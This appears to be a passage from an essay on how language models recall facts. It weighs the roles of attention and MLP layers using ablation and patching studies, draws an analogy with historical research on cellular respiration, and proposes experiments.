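The clearest evidence for an intermediate comes from a different kind of model. A diffusion language model fills in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text, and each position can draw on the words on both sides of it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied one with 8 billion weights, LLaDA-8B. They blanked out the subject of a fact so that the model lost the answer, then restored internal values from a normal run. On their scale, 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

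| Values restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attention output in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP outputs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |

Guo and colleagues think that attention in layer 0 adds the wording of the relation to the subject's position, and that the next eight MLP layers use this combination to look up the fact. The table alone doesn't establish this, because 0.238 and 0.781 add up to 1.019, which is not far from the joint result, so two additive contributions could produce a similar result.

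Their better evidence is about what the attention layer contributes. When the subject's tokens could draw only on the words of the relation, 84 per cent of the attention effect remained, compared with 21 per cent when they could draw only on one another. The estimates are rather uncertain, but they suggest that attention mostly supplies the relation here. The pattern also appeared in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B, and when the object was visible and the model had to supply the subject.

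The same experiments show how misleading it can be to test one layer at a time. The eight MLP layers together recovered 0.781, more than three times the most their separate effects could have added up to, since no single MLP layer exceeded about 0.03. Attention in layer 0 had an effect of about 0.23 by itself, so someone who tested only single layers would have credited attention with the lookup.

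In an ordinary model, the subject's position can draw only on earlier words, so this intermediate can't form there if the relation comes after the subject. It might form in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the relation comes first. Researchers could test this by comparing the two word orders.

### Adding up, or covering for each other?

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found separate contributions to the answer, but these are compatible with recall in successive steps. An MLP layer might retrieve "Seattle" and an attention head then pass it on, while another head raises the scores of cities in general.

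There is also good evidence of redundancy. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to process a subject. For the Merkel prompt, they passed her name through only some of the layers and filled the others with values from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it didn't need the skipped layers.

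They repeated this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The usual route ended early, on average at about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. But in more than 80 per cent of cases they found another set of layers that could produce the answer, usually ending much deeper in the model. They could combine the start of one route with the end of the other for about a third of the prompts.

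These routes consist of whole layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part, so they do not show that attention can substitute for MLPs. Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether the model uses the deeper routes in a normal run or they are leftovers from training.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives another reason to expect duplicate copies of a fact. It finds that models partly organize stored facts by the format of the question. After a knockout, a model might then fail to complete a sentence with a fact but still give that fact in answer to a different kind of question. A knockout experiment that tests only one format could miss the second copy.

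A component can become more helpful after a knockout without being a backup. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the right answer and another subtracts a fifth of whatever the first adds, leaving a lead of 4. With the first component removed, the second has nothing to subtract from, so its contribution rises from −1 to 0 and the model loses 4 points instead of 5. The smaller loss looks like partial repair, even though the model had no backup.

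Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found many such counterweights in four models judging whether statements were true or false. They reduced an important signal in stages instead of removing it all at once. Most of the components they tested responded almost linearly, whereas an emergency backup should stay inactive until the loss reaches some threshold. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. These proportions may not apply elsewhere, because they chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Judging a statement is also not quite the same as recalling a fact.

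Real backups and counterweights may also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M gradually lifted the suppression by other heads, and that the net backup response grew. Such a mixture would fit Beckmann and Queloz's argument that language models use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, and that simple ones persist alongside more sophisticated ones.

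### Different models, or one wrong account?

Diffusion models and ordinary models almost certainly need different accounts, because different information is available at the subject's position in each. The case for giving different ordinary models different accounts is weaker, because the tests by Choe and colleagues gave conflicting results for Qwen. If the early attention layers in Qwen only pass on the subject's name, the claim that those layers store facts is wrong.

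Even within one model family, the right account of recall may also depend on whether the question names its subject in text or shows it in a picture. Venhoff and colleagues estimated which layers mattered for recall in language models and in the vision-language models built on them. With text, early layers at the subject's name and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt both mattered. With pictures, only the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt mattered in the LLaVA models, while both sets of layers mattered in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

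### Methylene blue and activation patching

In 1924, methylene blue restored oxygen uptake in muscle that cyanide had poisoned. Venhoff and colleagues restored some recall in LLaVA models by copying in early MLP outputs from a text-only model. In both cases, the experimenters bypassed a step that wasn't working and supplied what came after it.

But the dye carried hydrogen that the poisoned muscle had itself removed from succinate, so it showed that the earlier step still worked. Copying in the MLP outputs is more like supplying the oxidase with cytochrome c that has already been reduced, because the outputs came from another model, which had already processed the subject's name and may have retrieved the answer. The experiment shows that the LLaVA model's later layers can use this information, but not that its own early layers could have produced it.

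A closer equivalent of the dye would use information the damaged model had produced itself. Hochman and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and others showing that, for many relations, a simple, roughly linear formula can recover the answer from the vector at the subject's last token. A researcher could block attention from "Space Needle" to the end of the prompt, apply the formula for cities to the vector at "le", and add the result at the last position. If the model then answered "Seattle", its earlier layers must have retrieved the fact, and the blocked attention would have been needed mainly to deliver it.

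The formula would have to come from other landmarks, because otherwise it could contain the answer itself. The rescue should also fail when the researcher knocks out the early MLP layers, just as the dye stays blue without a working dehydrogenase. The parallel with respiration suggests this experiment but does not predict its result.

Even a successful rescue might restore very little of the normal process, as with the poisoned sea-urchin eggs. A model might produce "Seattle" after patching and still fail to use the fact in a longer answer, so researchers should test more than the next word.

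### What would a convincing reconciliation need?

To reconcile the two accounts, researchers would need to find subtasks they can block separately and a link between them. Cytochrome was that link in respiration. For fact recall, it would be an intermediate result that one kind of layer writes and the other reads.

To show that attention writes an intermediate for the MLP layers, a researcher could do the following:

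1. Remove the proposed intermediate from the input to the MLP layers, leaving everything else the same. Recall should fail.
2. Knock out the attention layers and supply only the intermediate. Recall should return.
3. Knock out the MLP layers and supply the same intermediate. Recall should still fail.
4. Replace the intermediate with one from another prompt, for example one that asks for the architect instead of the city. The answer should change to match.

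The second and third results together would establish the order. If both layers were necessary but neither fed the other, supplying the attention layer's product would make up for its loss only if the MLP layer's own input was intact, so the fourth test is also needed to check that the MLP layers use the content of the intermediate.

The intermediates in ordinary models are still hard to identify. If early attention mainly assembles the subject's name, the full name should be recoverable from the model's internal values before the model retrieves the fact. Hochman and colleagues detected a full name along only 12.9 per cent of the usual routes in LLaMA and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. Their method may miss names that the model represents in another form, but these results give little support for the name as a distinct intermediate.

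They had more success with the vector that is ready for the later attention layers to use. When they replaced it with one for another person, the model nearly always stopped giving the right answer. But when they supplied only this vector and replaced the earlier ones, LLaMA still failed in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56 per cent. Processing later words apparently also required information from earlier stages. There may be several intermediates, or one that attention uses while the MLP layers are still adding to it.

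### Can philosophers' methods help?

Philosophers have applied Bechtel and Richardson's ideas to neural networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Marcin Rabiza recommends decomposition and localization, followed by recomposition, which means rebuilding the mechanism from its identified parts.

His best example comes from OpenAI, where Nick Cammarata and his colleagues traced how groups of neurons in an image-recognition network detect curves. They then reproduced the process by setting the weights of a blank network by hand, and the hand-set curve detectors responded much like the originals. Biochemists had similarly taken the respiratory chain apart and recombined its complexes. A hand-built model that recalled facts by the proposed steps would be good evidence that those steps are sufficient, though a trained model might still recall them differently.

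Rabiza also discusses an objection from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who doubts that a map of a neural network's parts will explain much when the parts are as small and numerous as neurons. He replies that researchers can use larger units, such as circuits or patterns of activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the related point that the obvious structural parts of a network, including attention heads, often don't correspond neatly to functions.

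Biochemists named dehydrogenases and the oxidase for what they do and then looked for the proteins, whereas engineers chose attention and MLP layers in advance and researchers are now looking for their functions. The real subtasks of recall might each use pieces of both kinds of layer, and that possibility is a problem for the whole dispute about them.

### Where the comparison with respiration breaks down

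The most serious difference is that every layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared sum. Leaving out some scaling, if x is the vector entering a layer, a is the attention output and m is the function that the MLP applies, then:

new vector = x + a + m(x + a)

The attention output goes into the MLP, as in a series of steps, and also stays in the sum, where it can affect the answer directly. It can therefore be both an intermediate and an additive contribution. A researcher can separate these roles by removing the attention output from the MLP's input but leaving it in the sum. An ordinary knockout removes it from both.

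An electron in the respiratory chain leaves one carrier when it moves to the next, so biochemists can count electrons and compare them with the oxygen used. Fact recall differs because a layer can read information from the shared sum without using it up, so there is no fixed total to divide between the layers.

Blocking the respiratory chain also makes electrons back up, which let biochemists use poisons to find the order of the carriers. The order of a transformer's layers is already known, but nothing backs up while it processes a token. Blocking layer 20 leaves the outputs of layers 1 to 19 unchanged, so it gives no information about what those layers were doing.

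Biologists could also expect similar cytochromes in yeast, insects and plants, because living things share ancestors. Language models trained from scratch by different companies have no such common ancestor. Similar designs and training texts may lead them to similar solutions, but finding a link in GPT-2 XL would not be strong evidence of the same link in Qwen.

Warburg and Wieland were trying to explain the same process, with a clear beginning and end, but "recall" can mean either storing a fact in the weights or retrieving it when the model answers a question. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews strong evidence from probing and editing that MLP layers store facts, but that evidence doesn't establish how much attention contributes to retrieving them. Hochman and colleagues point out that even "retrieval" is poorly defined, since it could mean gradually accumulating information or reaching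 a particular state from which the model can answer.

If one group means that MLP layers store a fact and another means that attention layers help to retrieve it, they don't disagree, and both can be right. They would disagree if they named different weights as containing the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, or different layers as the first to make "Seattle" available during a run.
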